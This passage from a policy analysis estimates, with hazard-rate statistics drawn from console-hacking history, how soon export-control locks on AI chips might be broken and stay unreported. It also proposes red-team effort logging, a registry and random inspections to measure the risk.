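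The third step is to calculate the probability of a break within t years, which for a constant hazard is

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

After five years, P is 70 percent if λ is 0.24 a year (λt = 1.2) and 22 percent if λ is 0.05 a year (λt = 0.25).

| Hazard per year | Basis | Broken within 1 year | Broken within 5 years | Chance of lasting 12.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | All 17 consoles, latest dates | 25% | 77% | 3% |
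| 0.24 | Upper bound from the Xbox One | 21% | 70% | 5% |
| 0.05 | Optimistic assumption | 5% | 22% | 54% |

The last column shows why one durable console can't settle how long hardware restrictions last. Lasting 12 years is unremarkable for a product with a hazard of 0.05 and unlikely, but still possible, for one with a hazard of 0.24. What is known about the Xbox One is therefore consistent both with the view that modern hardware resists attack and with the expectation that most chip locks will fail within five years.

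The lower hazard, 0.05, fits the console record worse than the higher one. Of the 13 consoles old enough to have lasted 12.3 years by March 2026, about seven should have done so at that hazard, and only one did. The Xbox One alone supports the lower hazard by about ten to one, because the chance of lasting that long is 54 percent at the lower hazard and 5 percent at the higher, but people discuss the Xbox One because it lasted. The lower hazard is therefore plausible only for someone with a specific reason to think that an AI chip will resemble the best console rather than the average one.

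A forecaster who gave the two hazards equal weight would put the chance of a break within five years at 46 percent. The weights are a guess, and even five years without a break would raise the weight on the lower hazard only from 50 to 72 percent.

The fourth step is to separate what has happened from what the public would know. Suppose private breaks become public at a constant rate μ. The probability that a break has both happened and become public by time t is

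1 − (μe^(−λt) − λe^(−μt)) / (μ − λ)

RAND's software study found an average private life of 6.9 years, which makes μ about 0.145 a year.

| Hazard per year | Broken within 5 years | Publicly known by then | Chance of a private break if none is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 70% | 24% | 61% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 7% | 17% |

On these assumptions, about two thirds of the breaks in the first five years would still be secret when those years ended. Even after five years with no reported breaks, the chance that someone was already getting around the restriction would range from one in six to more than one in two. The software lag may be too long for a chip that has many weaknesses or that inspectors examine regularly, and a shorter lag would make the public record more informative.

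The forecast also depends on how many products' restrictions must remain unbroken. If a government relies on ten chip models whose restrictions fail independently, each with a hazard of 0.05 per year, the chance that at least one is broken within five years is 1 − exp(−2.5), or 92 percent. If all ten share one design, the chance is about 22 percent, but a single break could defeat the restrictions on all ten. Independent failures are easier to tolerate than a shared one if the policy only needs most chips to stay where they are.

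These estimates assume a constant hazard. The stronger mechanisms in the Chip Security Act might not be mandatory until about 2030, and AI tools are already reducing the skilled labour that an attack requires. Hazards estimated from hobbyists working between 2000 and 2026 may therefore be much too low for the period when the chips would be in use. But defenders can use the same tools to find flaws before launch, so it is uncertain whether the hazard will rise or fall.

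### Data to collect before deployment

Chipmakers and governments could replace some of these guesses with measurements before anyone relies on the mechanisms. For example, they could give teams sample chips, pay them to log their hours and spending, and offer a prize for breaking the restrictions. Paying for the logs matters because an ordinary bounty records only the winners. An unclaimed prize could mean that nobody tried, or that someone succeeded and sold the method to a buyer who paid more.

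Suppose 20 teams each spend 500 hours trying to break a chip and all fail. The rule of three, with hours in place of years, then excludes success rates above 3 in 10,000 hours. The average effort needed to break the chip could still be as low as about 3,300 hours, or $330,000 at $100 an hour. That would reassure a vendor worried about hobbyists, but a state could put 50 people on the problem, log 2,000 hours a week, and might break the chip in less than two weeks.

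To show that a break takes at least 100,000 hours on average, the teams would have to work about 300,000 hours without success. At $100 an hour, this would cost $30 million, or 1 percent of the value of a cluster of 100,000 chips. The calculation assumes that each hour is an independent chance of success, which overstates the evidence if all the teams try the same ideas. Teams with different skills and equipment would provide more information for the same money.

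Red teams, which attack a product at its owner's request, could publish their failures in the same form. A useful report would give the number of people and hours, the equipment, the number of chips destroyed, the inside information the team received, and the reason it stopped. Smart-card laboratories already record most of this when they score a product. Vendors may worry that such reports would help attackers, but they could withhold the methods and still publish the effort and the outcome, which are enough for an estimate.

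After deployment, a registry with fixed definitions is still needed, and the Chip Security Act contains the beginnings of one. According to Rehman, the committee's text would require reports to Commerce whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, including when there is evidence of tampering or attempted tampering. It would also allow Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip. Rehman wants that record to be mandatory to support enforcement and future treaties. The record would also be useful statistically because it would provide a full list of exported chips, whereas historians had to reconstruct the equivalent list for consoles afterwards.

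The reports alone would be misleading because they would include false alarms and miss some successful attacks. A failed check may only mean that a server lost its connection, so the registry should record the cause of each entry, separating outages, repairs, failed attacks and successful ones. A successful deception would produce no report, because the chip would appear to be in the right place.

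Random inspections of chips that have passed their checks could estimate how often a chip passes when it isn't where it is supposed to be. If inspectors chose 300 such chips at random from the whole registry and found every one in place, they could exclude a false-report rate above 1 percent. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, up to 1,000 could still be missing. To lower that limit to 100, inspectors would have to check 3,000 chips and find them all in place.

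Commerce may not have the staff for this. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to add work for the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Those ten would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress on whether the mechanisms work.
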